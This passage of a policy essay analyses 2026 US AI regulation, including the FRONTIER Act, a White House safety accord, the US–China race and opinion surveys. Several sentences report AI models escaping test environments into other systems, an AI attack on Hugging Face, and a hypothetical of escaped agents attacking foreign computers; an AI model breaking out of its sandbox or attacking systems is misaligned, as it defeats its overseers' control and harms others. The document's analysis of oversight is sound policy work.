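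The people who blocked preemption in 2025 gained by holding out. They rejected a moratorium that offered them nothing in return, and seventeen months later the leading bill had audits, emergency powers and room for stricter state laws. Leicht anticipated this in January 2026, writing that Democrats could delay because they could probably get any law then available on better terms in the next Congress. A few months earlier, he had wanted safety advocates to accept broader preemption quickly in exchange for narrow federal rules, because he expected the politics to get worse for them. Judging by the bill's terms, that has not happened so far.

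However, Claude Mythos, the Hugging Face attack and an election all came in between, and advocates could not have counted on any of them. The holdouts were also waiting only in Congress. While it did nothing, states passed the laws that Trahan's revision would now protect, and each new state law makes preemption harder. Andy Jung of TechFreedom, a think tank, made this point from the other side in Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Debate In Congress’s Hands* (2026), warning that "the longer you wait, the harder it gets to do preemption." These events fit klevanoff's advice better than Flynn's, because delay in Washington helped people who were already acting in California and New York.

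### How the states compare with a federal law

According to the vacuum argument, worse actors will make the rules if Congress stays out. Whether the states are worse depends on the federal alternative. In 2025 the realistic alternative was the moratorium, which would have stopped SB 53 and the RAISE Act and put nothing in their place. Compared with that, the states were clearly the more careful actors, contrary to the argument.

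The three state laws compare less favourably with the FRONTIER Act. Its strictest duties would fall on companies with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years. Each would have to retain a licensed outside organisation that can see unredacted records at any time. If that organisation found an imminent risk of catastrophe, it would have 72 hours to refer the matter to the Commerce Secretary. The Secretary could then suspend the model's development, release or internal use for 45 days on preliminary findings, or for a renewable 90 days on full findings. Defying such an order could cost $10 million per violation per day, or $900 million over 90 days. None of the state laws creates a similar power to suspend a model.

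As introduced in July, however, the FRONTIER Act would also have stopped states from adding new duties in the areas it covers. If the federal rules proved weak or an administration declined to enforce them, states could not have compensated with new rules of their own. Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project said the June draft "replaces a state floor with a federal ceiling", as quoted in the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. Fiefia objected to its duration, telling a panel on 1 December that "three years is a lifetime in AI", according to Keith (2026), in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*.

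The industry's main complaint about state AI laws is that they form a patchwork. The trade group CCIA counted 1,134 state AI bills in 2025, of which 131 became law, and estimated that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion by 2035. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) notes that the estimate depends on the group's own assumptions about how fast businesses would adopt AI. The complaint has some force for laws on chatbots or hiring, where state requirements differ, but it is weak for frontier developers because the three state laws that cover them are nearly the same. A company that reports every serious incident within 72 hours, or within a day if lives are at immediate risk, will rarely miss a deadline under any of the three.

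### The FTC and the courts

In July the FTC argued that federal rules override some state AI laws, but in October it confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible violations of consumer protection law, CBS News reported. It did not have to wait for Congress, because it can already act against unfair or deceptive business practices. State law may even have given it more grounds to act. If California makes a company publish a safety plan and the company ignores it, the company has arguably misled the public.

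But the FTC can do little until a company has made a false claim or treated consumers unfairly, and it has no licensed auditors inside the developers. Its priorities can also change with the president, who can now dismiss its members at will. It is clearly worse than a federal safety law, though it would be a useful addition to one.

Courts have the same weakness, since they mostly act after somebody has been hurt. Tech Policy Press reported that eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI in October 2026, alleging that it had presented ChatGPT as safe when it was not. If they win, other companies will have a strong reason to be careful with chatbots for children. But lawsuits are poorly suited to a danger whose first clear case might be a disaster. They can also work against rules, as the two against Colorado did.

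### The White House accord

The companies filled part of the gap themselves. On 29 September 2026 Trump and six executives, from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, "super intelligence" being Trump's new official name for AI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of control that companies training or releasing frontier models should have:

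- Internal controls would monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, during both training and use. They would cover hacking, biological and chemical dangers, and models that break into systems they were not meant to enter.
- A separate internal team would check that the controls work and that somebody fixes the problems it finds.
- An independent outside auditor or evaluator would assess the controls as well.
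- An independent committee of the company's board would receive reports from all of these people and make sure that the company acts on them.

Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta had recently disclosed that their models had got out of test environments and into other systems, so the clause about break-ins described a problem the signers already had. The executives also agreed to meet regularly to set common standards. According to the text, the measures might one day become law.

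The accord has no penalties. Trump called it "morally binding" and said the companies should police themselves. Hindustan Times reports that Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Jeff Bezos of Amazon came to the meeting but did not sign.

The accord calls for outside assessors, which the California and New York laws lack. If an assessor finds something alarming, the accord sends that finding to a committee of the company's own board, which may have to choose between safety and a release worth billions of dollars. The proposed FRONTIER Act could instead send the finding to an official with the power to stop the model.

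The accord therefore fills the gap less securely than a federal law would. It might also delay such a law, because a president who dislikes new rules can point to it as proof that the problem is under control. There is no sign yet that it has changed what Congress does. OpenAI has asked for binding rules, and so has Amodei in *Policy on the AI Exponential*. He explains that Anthropic at first backed only transparency laws because nobody knew exactly what the risks would look like.

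If Congress turned the accord's four layers into law, the companies would find most of the duties familiar. They are less likely to welcome Trahan's revision, because it lets every state go further and so doesn't provide a single national rule, the main thing preemption offered them. Matt Schruers, who runs CCIA, said on the 1 December panel that preemption for its own sake was not really an objective and that the question was whether the country would have "a harmonized national approach or not".

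## Rivalry between states and the China argument

Even a harmonized American law would not bind Chinese developers, which is a common objection to strict rules. Governments make the argument that worse actors will fill the gap in two forms. One is that a country that slows down hands the lead to a rival, so it should race. The other is that a country that stays out of international rule-making lets others write the rules, so it should seek influence early. In 2025 the United States raced to keep its lead but pulled back from much of the rule-making.

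### The case for staying ahead

*Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) quotes Senator Ted Cruz's claim that the way to beat China is to "outrace them in innovation, not saddle AI developers with European-style regulations." President Trump has said that "whoever wins AI wins", according to Business Day's *Trump dismisses ‘very negative forces’ warning over AI risks* (2026). IANS reports that he also said, at the signing of the White House accord, that there would probably be no second place. If he is right, even a small lead could justify taking a lot of risk.

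AI companies give reasons why it matters which country leads. OpenAI told the US government in March 2025 that the Chinese Communist Party was determined to overtake the United States by 2030. Anthropic argues that "democracies, not authoritarian regimes, must lead in AI development and deployment", because the leaders can shape the rules and norms for these systems. This argument adds a premise missing from Trump's slogan, that whoever took the lead instead would be worse.

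China's leaders also talk about AI as a contest. Abiri reports that Xi Jinping told the Politburo in April 2025 that AI was a strategic technology, urged officials to master high-end chips, and warned of unprecedented risks. A year earlier, China's ambassador to the United Nations had said that countries that fall behind will lose the initiative. But China mostly presents itself as a country others are trying to hold back. At the 2023 British summit, its delegate insisted on every country's equal right to develop and use AI.

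Since 2023, Chinese developers have had to pass security assessments before offering chatbots to the public, and Abiri cites a finding that this delayed Baidu's chatbot by about six months. The rules are strict about political content but seem to do less about hacking. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* describes a joint British and American test of a model from the Beijing company Moonshot. Anyone can download the model's weights, and its safeguards did not block software exploit development or offensive hacking. This is decent evidence that some Chinese developers are less careful than the leading American ones, although the model that attacked Hugging Face came from OpenAI.

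### How far Chinese models trail

Estimates of how many months Chinese models trail American ones agree fairly well. According to the research group Epoch AI, every frontier model since 2023 has come from the United States, and Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of 4 to 14. In April 2026 the American testing institute CAISI (2026) estimated that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind.

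The trend is less clear. CAISI thought the gap was widening, but The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* cited an independent index that showed it staying roughly constant. On hacking alone, the gap shrank. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that the best open models matched closed models released four to seven months earlier, compared with six to ten months through most of 2025.

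On other measures, China looks almost level with the United States. Stanford's 2026 AI Index put the gap between the best American and Chinese models at 2.7% (Caixin Global, 2026). Mint's *DeepSeek narrows AI gap with US rivals to just 3%* gives a similar figure from Bloomberg Intelligence, based on scores of 81.1 for DeepSeek and 83.4 for Anthropic on one benchmark. But scores bunch together near the top of a test, so a model can be months behind and still answer almost as many questions. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat*, cites a wider gap on another index, with scores of 65 and 47. Measuring the gap in months is more useful here, because the question is how long the United States could slow down without losing its lead.

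Trump said in September that the American lead was at least a year and perhaps a year and a half. Most of these measurements suggest a lead closer to half that.

### Chips and copying

Tarun Chhabra of Anthropic told the Senate in December 2025 that access to advanced chips and the tools for making them was the "single most significant, controllable factor" that could let China close the gap (Chhabra (2025)). Earlier that year, Amodei had argued in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* that DeepSeek's success made limits on chip sales more important. Abiri draws the opposite lesson, because DeepSeek came close with less capable chips even though the United States had about ten times China's computing power in 2025.

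Chhabra's view has held up better since then, because Chinese developers have stayed months behind. Qian, in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, finds that the other advantages people credit to China are weak. China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States but lacks the advanced chips to turn it into computing power. Of 100 Chinese-origin AI researchers who worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 still did in 2025. However, nobody has measured how far behind Chinese developers would be without export controls.

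Chinese companies also learn from American models by distillation, which means training one model on another's answers. In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, according to TokenFeed. Ahmed reports that defences against distillation, together with new curbs on renting chips, might widen the American lead to as much as nine months. That would be only a month or two more than the usual estimates.

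Rivals' reliance on copying weakens the claim that one of them would take over the lead. A company that depends on distillation can get close to the frontier, but it has less to copy as it catches up, and to move ahead it needs its own research and chips.

### How much slowing the lead allows

In his September essay on pacing, Amodei accepted that democracies can slow down only by as much as they lead. Suppose China is eight months behind and keeps its present speed. If American developers halved their speed, the lead would last 16 months, and if they stopped completely, it would last eight. In both cases they would reach a given capability eight months later than they otherwise would have, which is the longest delay the lead allows.

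Amodei hoped to gain a year or two. The present lead is too short for that, so the United States would need either a longer lead or China's agreement. TokenFeed says Anthropic expects a lead of 12 to 24 months if Washington closes loopholes in its chip controls and passes laws against distillation. That is longer than the nine months Ahmed mentions.

Smaller steps fit within the lead. The AI Futures Project expects Amodei's proposed 60-to-90-day wait to cause a delay of at most about five months, which is shorter than the average gap on Epoch's index but longer than the smallest.

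Qian asked people in Washington how far ahead the United States would have to be before it felt able to slow down, and nobody had a clear answer. Qian concluded that, in practice, the answer was always that a larger lead would be better. Without a figure set in advance, "get ahead first" can justify putting off a slowdown indefinitely, however large the measured lead.

### The Regulation Sacrifice

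Abiri, a law professor at Peking University, calls one version of this thinking the Regulation Sacrifice. This is the view that moving a month faster does more for national security than removing any risk through oversight, so a country should race to win and wait until afterwards to write the rules. Abiri argues that this view depends on three premises and that all three are false.

One premise is that a lead lasts. Abiri cites Stanford figures showing that the gap between the best American and Chinese models shrank from 9.26% in January 2024 to 1.70% in February 2025. At that rate the gap would have closed by about May 2025, but Stanford still found one in 2026. American developers don't keep any particular advantage for long, but so far they have replaced each one before losing it.

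The China argument also assumes that safety rules slow developers down enough to matter. Abiri replies that 67% of companies in a trial of a federal risk-management framework said it had streamlined their internal reviews, and that financial start-ups in a British regulatory scheme raised 15% more money. These comparisons are weak because companies that expected a burden could stay out of both. Some of Abiri's own examples suggest that rules can cause long delays. American regulators cut the median time for approving a drug from 26.6 months to 9.9, but a ten-month wait for each AI model would use up more than the whole average lead, and a six-month wait like Baidu's would use up most of it. Publishing a safety plan or reporting an incident, as California requires, takes a developer very little time. The China argument therefore has some force against slow licensing but almost none against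 the laws that American states have passed.

The last premise is that developing powerful AI first makes a country safer overall. Abiri thinks a race without rules puts tools for disinformation and biological weapons into more hands, and tempts countries to deploy systems they can't control. But Abiri concedes that sacrificing rules might be rational if a year of superiority were decisive. Others believe it could be. Janet Egan and colleagues at the Center for a New American Security, whom Abiri cites as disagreeing, consider it critical that AI breakthroughs happen in the United States.

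Both sides cite the speed of China's progress, so it can't settle the question. Abiri sees it as a reason not to give up safety for a lead that will soon be gone. David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, took Moonshot's success as proof that the United States must not slow AI down with excessive regulation, according to NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before*. They disagree about how much a lead of a few months matters. If AI soon does most AI research, such a lead could matter far more than it did in 2024, and Abiri's figures predate that change.

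### Who writes the international rules

The United States and China both signed the declaration at Britain's 2023 summit, which, as Abiri notes, committed them only to meeting again. At the Paris summit in February 2025, Vice President J.D. Vance warned against excessive regulation. The United States and Britain declined to sign the closing statement, which China and about 60 other countries signed. That September, a White House official told the UN Security Council that the United States rejected centralised international control of AI.

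China moved to fill the gap in AI governance in July 2025, three days after the White House published a plan for winning the AI race. Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, probably to be based in Shanghai. He presented it as a way to share AI with poorer countries and to coordinate rules, but did not say what powers it would have or who would join.

In February 2026 the UN General Assembly approved the 40 members of a new scientific panel on AI by 117 votes to 2, despite opposition from the United States. The panel can publish assessments but can't bind anyone.

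Others did fill the gap, as the vacuum argument predicts, but they have mostly offered advice. The foreign law that most constrains American developers is the European Union's AI Act, which the European Commission proposed four years before the Paris summit. The rules that most constrain Chinese developers are American export controls, and The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* notes that the United States imposed those unilaterally in October 2022. A country that makes the best models and controls the supply of chips can evidently leave a committee and keep much of its influence, though a country with neither advantage would lose more by staying away.

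### Reactions to the call for pacing

Both governments objected to Amodei's call in September 2026 for the industry to slow down. Within hours, Trump told reporters in Ireland that "very negative forces" were bringing up things that would not happen, though he also said "we could put guardrails". Two days later he wrote that there was a "sick conspiracy" against AI and data centres, and that only China was happy about it.

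*Trump Says US Already Has The Power To Rein In AI Firms*, published by Asianet Newsable, reports that China's Foreign Ministry rejected attempts to curb the country's technology, and that the state-backed Global Times accused Amodei of a "Cold War" mentality. Hsiao (2026) reports in *Trump calls AI slowdown a conspiracy that helps China* that Chinese state media also described the proposal as a strategy of containment. European governments said that halting AI was not an option, though Amodei had not suggested halting it.

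The Chinese objections were mainly to his wish to keep advanced chips out of China, so they are weak evidence of whether Beijing would slow down as part of a fair exchange. They do point to a problem in his plan. The United States needs a bigger lead to slow down alone for longer, but the measures that would widen the lead make China less likely to join a slowdown later. Garekar (2026) judged in *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* that global cooperation was unlikely before a major incident.

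### The talks in Washington and Shenzhen

Less than two weeks after Trump's post, he and Xi agreed in Washington on two modest measures. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) describes a channel for reporting AI incidents and a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next exchange due by November. The incident channel could matter a great deal in an emergency. If AI agents escaped from an American company and attacked Chinese computers, American officials could use it to explain that nobody had ordered the attack. The channel would not slow AI down, however. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* quotes Trump as saying that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes."

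Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said afterwards they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI, and that AI should not act autonomously in major military actions. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) adds that China's state news agency reported Xi's more general wish to "ensure that AI remains under human control". Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) notes that neither government has explained how the military agreement would work. "Involved" could mean that a person approves each strike or only that a person starts the campaign. The phrase "appropriate human oversight" in Google's Pentagon contract is similarly vague.

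The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* reports that Washington had tightened its chip restrictions only days earlier and that China was threatening countermeasures. The autumn talks are therefore fair evidence that the two rivals can cooperate on accidents and discuss limits on weapons while they compete. Neither has offered to slow down, and no public account suggests that either asked the other to.

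### The Manchester Compact

Britain, which did not sign the Paris statement, is now trying to lead on AI governance. On 30 November 2026 Prime Minister Andy Burnham proposed a "Manchester Compact" for the G20, a group of large economies that includes the United States and China. IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards* lists four principles, none of which limits how fast AI advances: humans should be able to oversee AI systems and intervene, developers should disclose risks and report incidents, independent experts should assess how companies manage those risks, and AI should benefit the public.

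Burnham based the proposal on a letter from Britain's AI Security Institute. HeadTopics' *UK PM Burnham warns AI could outpace human control* (2026) reports that the institute thinks AI capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to control them, though the institute called this view highly uncertain. It is due to publish draft technical standards before the G20 meets in Miami in December, which is the kind of early influence klevanoff recommended.

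But the leaders are not due to agree on the compact until 27–28 November 2027. If Chinese developers stay seven months behind, they will have passed today's American level long before then. Burnham himself said the world could not wait that long to act. When The Economist asked him early in November whether Britain could get Washington and Beijing to agree on supervising AI, he said it "feels challenging" (Hornung, 2026, *Burnham*).

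### What verification would require

Governments can sign the 2026 agreements without inspections because the agreements set no measurable limits. But in a slowdown, each side would want proof that the other had slowed too.

Large training runs are the easiest part to check. In training, an Nvidia H100, a common AI chip, performs about 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, so a run of 10^26 operations would take 30,000 of them a little over three months. They would draw roughly 40 megawatts, a small fraction of the power used by the largest AI sites. Satellite images can't show whether the chips in a building are training a new model or answering customers' questions. Inspectors would need a register of advanced chips, including those China makes itself or smuggles in, and records of what each big cluster had been used for.

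Better algorithms are much harder to monitor than large training runs, because a few researchers with modest computing power can find one. An agreement that limited only large runs would still let each country advance through better algorithms. Covering algorithms too would require people inside the companies, like the embedded evaluators Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to admit, and each government would suspect the other's inspectors of stealing secrets. Similarly, Stalin probably would not have accepted inspectors under the Baruch Plan. American companies could at least test at home whether such evaluators can check whether a company is keeping a promise without exposing a model's weights.

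A country can check some foreign AI models without permission. The British and American institutes could test Moonshot's model because its weights were public. But this works only after a release, and a country that wanted to cheat would keep its best model secret.

Inspections don't have to be perfect if they catch cheating quickly. A country that is eight months ahead and discovers cheating after three months can resume development before it loses its lead. The country that is behind has no lead to protect it during such a delay, so China would have reason to demand stricter inspections than the United States needs for itself.

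## Surveys of opinion and counts of who shapes policy

A slowdown that bound every country would need support from the people who build AI and from voters. The best-known survey of AI researchers, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024), asked about almost exactly that kind of slowdown. It was conducted in autumn 2023 and drew responses from 2,778 people who had published in six leading AI conferences and journals, about 15% of those contacted. It asked respondents what rate of global AI progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic for humanity's future, on the assumption that any change in speed "affects all projects equally."

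About 35% of the researchers preferred slower progress, 27% the current speed and 38% faster progress. These figures include the 5% who chose "much slower" and the 16% who chose "much faster". Respondents were told to assume that any change in speed would apply equally to all projects. Rivals would therefore slow down too, so the argument that someone worse will take over doesn't apply, and the split reflects disagreement about speed itself. The researchers agreed much more about safety research, with 70% wanting society to give it a higher priority.

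A team at University College London ran a larger survey in June and July 2024, emailing nearly 100,000 people who had published AI papers. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) analysed 4,260 replies. Tech Brew (2025) reported that four in ten respondents said AI shouldn't be developed as quickly as possible, while 29% said it should. Someone who is happy with the current speed could also reject "as quickly as possible", so this result may not show more caution than the earlier one.

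The two surveys seem to disagree much more about danger. Depending on the question, between 38% and 51% of the researchers in Grace's survey gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as human extinction. When the London team asked "What one thing most worries you about AI?", only 3% named existential risk. O'Donovan and colleagues think that asking for probabilities of catastrophe hides the variety of researchers' concerns, and they note that the group behind the earlier survey specialises in existential risk. But a question that allows only one worry is biased too, because a researcher can put the chance of extinction at 10% and still worry most about misinformation, which is already here. Hardly anyone worried most about the pace of AI. In the full list of answers, which Karanam published in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, 1.6% named its speed and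 1.0% feared that progress would stall.

Both surveys predate the acceleration that alarmed Amodei in 2026. The newer evidence comes from smaller or self-selected groups. Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 leading researchers in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026). Twenty named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks, but they disagreed about how to govern it. In July 2026, 1,134 employees of companies building frontier models signed an open letter on the same danger, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026). They asked Washington to support an international effort to build the tools for pacing AI, but did not ask any company to slow down yet. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network told Fortune (2026)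 that the signers he had spoken to "don't want a pause." The letter doesn't show what colleagues who didn't sign believe.

Surveys rarely ask researchers when to regulate, which is the question Flynn and klevanoff disagreed about. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025) is an exception, though it covers only AI that might have experiences of its own. On a scale from −2 to 2, researchers gave an average of −0.09 to regulating now and −0.10 to regulating once such systems exist or soon will. As a group, they evidently had no preference between early and late rules, at least for this kind of AI. They rejected never regulating, at −1.17. The public was much more in favor of regulating now, at 0.81.

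### What specialists in AI governance want

In October and November 2022, Michael Aird and Max Räuker of the think tank Rethink Priorities surveyed 229 people they believed knew AI governance well, and 107 replied. They asked how respondents would feel about funding each of 53 possible goals for the field, because it still lacked a clear strategy. Five years earlier, Flynn had advised waiting for that clarity, so his critics were right at least that it would take a long time.

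By February 2026 some of the field's leaders had moved a long way from the consensus Flynn described. The organisers of the Summit on Existential Security, a small meeting for people who work on risks to humanity's survival, surveyed the attendees, and 59 agreed to share their answers. One question asked which areas most needed significantly more resources, and attendees could pick up to three from a list of 14. Advocacy, policy and governance, corporate advocacy, and relations between China and the United States ranked highest. Technical safety research came tenth, with 15% choosing it.

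Respondents may still have thought technical research important, because the question was about extra resources and an area that already has plenty can rank low. The organisers also chose whom to invite. One researcher in the field complained that the guests represented perhaps 30% of thinking about AI safety and were mostly hearing their own views repeated. The survey is decent evidence that influential people in this community now favour early influence, but it does little to show that they are right.

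The Institute for Security and Technology surveyed 111 national security practitioners and policymakers between April and July 2026 (Mauro, 2026, *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence*). The institute's *Safety Takes a Back Seat* reports that 61% put the probability of an AI catastrophe at or above the threshold they would set for pushing to maintain American leadership. This seems to mean that most already thought the danger too great to justify pushing for the lead, though the wording is awkward enough that some respondents may have read it differently.

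### What the American public says

Most Americans think AI is moving too fast. In February 2026, 63% said it was advancing too quickly, 19% said at about the right pace, 2% said too slowly and 16% were not sure, according to Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly*. In a poll by the Associated Press and NORC that autumn, 64% said too fast, 27% about right and 8% too slow, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026).

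Claude Mythos and the attack on Hugging Face both came between those two polls, yet the share saying "too fast" hardly changed. Different pollsters ran the polls, so the comparison could miss a small shift. Still, the public's worry does not seem to have come from the incidents that changed minds in the White House, since most people were already worried.

Most people also want more regulation. Quinnipiac University (2026) found in March that 74% of adults said the government was not doing enough to regulate how people use AI, up from 69% when it asked the same question eleven months earlier. The Annenberg Public Policy Center surveyed 1,330 adults in February and March and found that 65% thought the government had done "too little".

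These majorities hold when surveys raise competition with China, but many Americans also want their country to stay ahead. Swartz reports in *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* that a majority of 2,702 registered voters in April 2026 preferred stricter rules even if China might take the lead. In July, 43% of Americans told Pew Research Center (2026) that it was extremely or very important for the United States to lead the world in AI, and 22% said it was not too important or not at all important. In a September survey of 2,051 adults by CBS News and YouGov, most wanted AI to slow down, but most also thought the country must develop it faster than China (CBS News, *Will AI harm humans?*). A country with a lead of about eight months can slow down and stay ahead only for a short time unless China slows down too.

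### How the choices on offer change the answers

Pollsters can get very different results on the same subject by changing the alternative they offer respondents. The clearest examples come from AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), based on an online survey of 1,007 likely voters on 10 and 11 June. Two others come from comparing polls by TechNet (2025), a technology trade group that surveyed 1,978 registered voters, with polls by other organisations, including Fox News' *Voters say go slow on AI development*, which surveyed 1,001 registered voters in December 2025.

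| Subject | One version | Another version |
|---|---|---|
| Banning AI more powerful than today's until research proves it safe | 63%, if the alternative is no regulation | 21%, if the alternative is mandatory safety standards |
| Banning local data centres | 57%, if the alternative has no AI rules | 38%, if the alternative has safety rules |
| Congress as the main authority on AI | 49%, against the president or someone else (TechNet) | 24%, with the industry and the states also on the list (Fox News) |
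| National rules and state laws | 69% call a single national standard important (TechNet) | 16% would bar states from regulating AI (AI Policy Institute) |

The first row is the most relevant to claims of public support for a pause. Data for Progress asked more than 1,300 likely voters about a bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar. Common Dreams reports that 68% supported pausing advanced AI temporarily and banning superintelligence permanently. A similar share, 63%, preferred a ban to no regulation. If the pollsters had also offered strict standards without a ban, many of those supporters would probably have chosen them.

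Both sides can cite the last row. TechNet told respondents in its question that a national standard would let start-ups compete against bigger companies, but a person can like that without wanting to stop states from regulating. Half of the AI Policy Institute's respondents wanted states to regulate until Congress passes a law, and another 20% wanted states to set their own rules indefinitely. The holdouts who blocked preemption in 2025 were therefore closer to public opinion than the moratorium's sponsors were.

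The AI Policy Institute asked eight questions about federal oversight and found majorities in favour on all of them, ranging from 59% to 78%. The highest figure came from a question that asked people to choose between standards and no regulation at all, an option few politicians now propose. The lowest came from a question about testing models for national-security risks. The institute also found 86% support for a guaranteed "off switch", but this result is less informative because people tend to agree with reasonable-sounding statements that mention no drawbacks.

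None of these questions shows whether people would choose a candidate because of the candidate's position on AI. In the Associated Press poll, about four in ten people trusted neither party on AI. A legislator who ignores a majority of this kind may lose few votes, which leaves more room for organised groups to shape policy.

### Who is in the room

Businesses have far more access to policymakers than campaigners do. Corporate Europe Observatory, which monitors lobbying in Brussels, counted 97 meetings about AI that senior European Commission officials held in 2023, while the AI Act was under negotiation. Industry had 84, including ten for Google, while civil society had 12 and academics one. In Washington, the campaign group Public Citizen counted more than 3,400 people lobbying the federal government on AI in 2023, about twice as many as the year before. That number includes anyone who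 listed AI among other subjects, and the lobbyists' clients wanted many different things.

AI developers and their investors fund both sides in elections, so election money is less one-sided than the meetings. Leading the Future, a political committee backed by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said it raised $125 million in 2025 to help candidates who favour light national rules. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates who want stronger safeguards. A win for a committee's candidate wouldn't prove that its money mattered, because committees tend to back people who are already likely to win.

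Few people lobby for safety rules. In 2025 Green-Lowe searched the websites of relevant organisations and staff profiles on LinkedIn, and counted the equivalent of 202.5 full-time AI governance researchers and 55.75 full-time advocates in the United States. He rounded this ratio of 3.6 to 1 down to three researchers for every advocate when he argued that some researchers should change jobs. He didn't publish the list of names, but he offered to share it with anyone who had a good reason to see it, and said it could easily be rebuilt from public information. His advocacy group was short of money, which gave him an interest in the result.

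His ratio is fairly robust to the choices he described. He left out the ten people at his own organisation, and counting all of them as advocates lowers the ratio to 3.1. He also left out 22 staff at Epoch AI, and counting them as researchers raises it to 4.0. When he allowed for the time researchers spend talking to officials, he got about 2.8. His definition of the field could cause a larger error, because he excluded professors without a policy affiliation and campaigners whose main subject is something else, such as jobs or privacy.

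These counts support the first premise of the vacuum argument more strongly than its defenders usually need. Others are already involved in AI policy in much larger numbers, so a careful group that stays out doesn't leave an empty place for them to fill. But this also weakens the case that any one group's absence changes much. One more advocate would have raised Green-Lowe's total by less than 2%, and one more civil-society meeting in Brussels would have made the count 84 to 13.

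The numbers do not predict results very well either. Industry had seven times as many of those Commission meetings as civil society in 2023, yet the AI Act still included binding duties for the largest models. Industry may have weakened those duties or prevented stricter ones, but the number of meetings doesn't measure how much influence it had.

### Whether one more advocate makes a difference

Political scientists have tested whether calls from constituents change how legislators vote, though not on AI. Daniel Bergan and Richard Cole worked with a Michigan campaign that asked constituents to phone their state legislators about an anti-bullying bill. They randomly chose which legislators would get the calls. They reported in 2015 that the calls made a legislator about 12 percentage points more likely to support the bill. At that rate, a campaign would have to reach eight or nine legislators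 to gain one vote. That could matter in a close vote, such as the House's approval of the AI moratorium by a single vote in May 2025.

Matthew Camp, Michael Schwam-Baird and Adam Zelizer, however, found no effect in four field experiments on lobbying in two state legislatures. Access can also depend on money. Joshua Kalla and David Broockman had a liberal group ask congressional offices for meetings between members of Congress and local supporters. The group told only some offices that the supporters were political donors, and those offices were three to four times as likely to provide a member of Congress or a senior aide.

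The effect could be smaller for AI policy than in these cases because AI policy faces industry lobbying, which an anti-bullying bill does not. It could also be larger, because many officials have heard very little about the most advanced AI, and a first conversation may change more than later ones. That was klevanoff's argument about first impressions, and a researcher could test it by briefing a random half of a new legislature's members and comparing how the two halves later vote.
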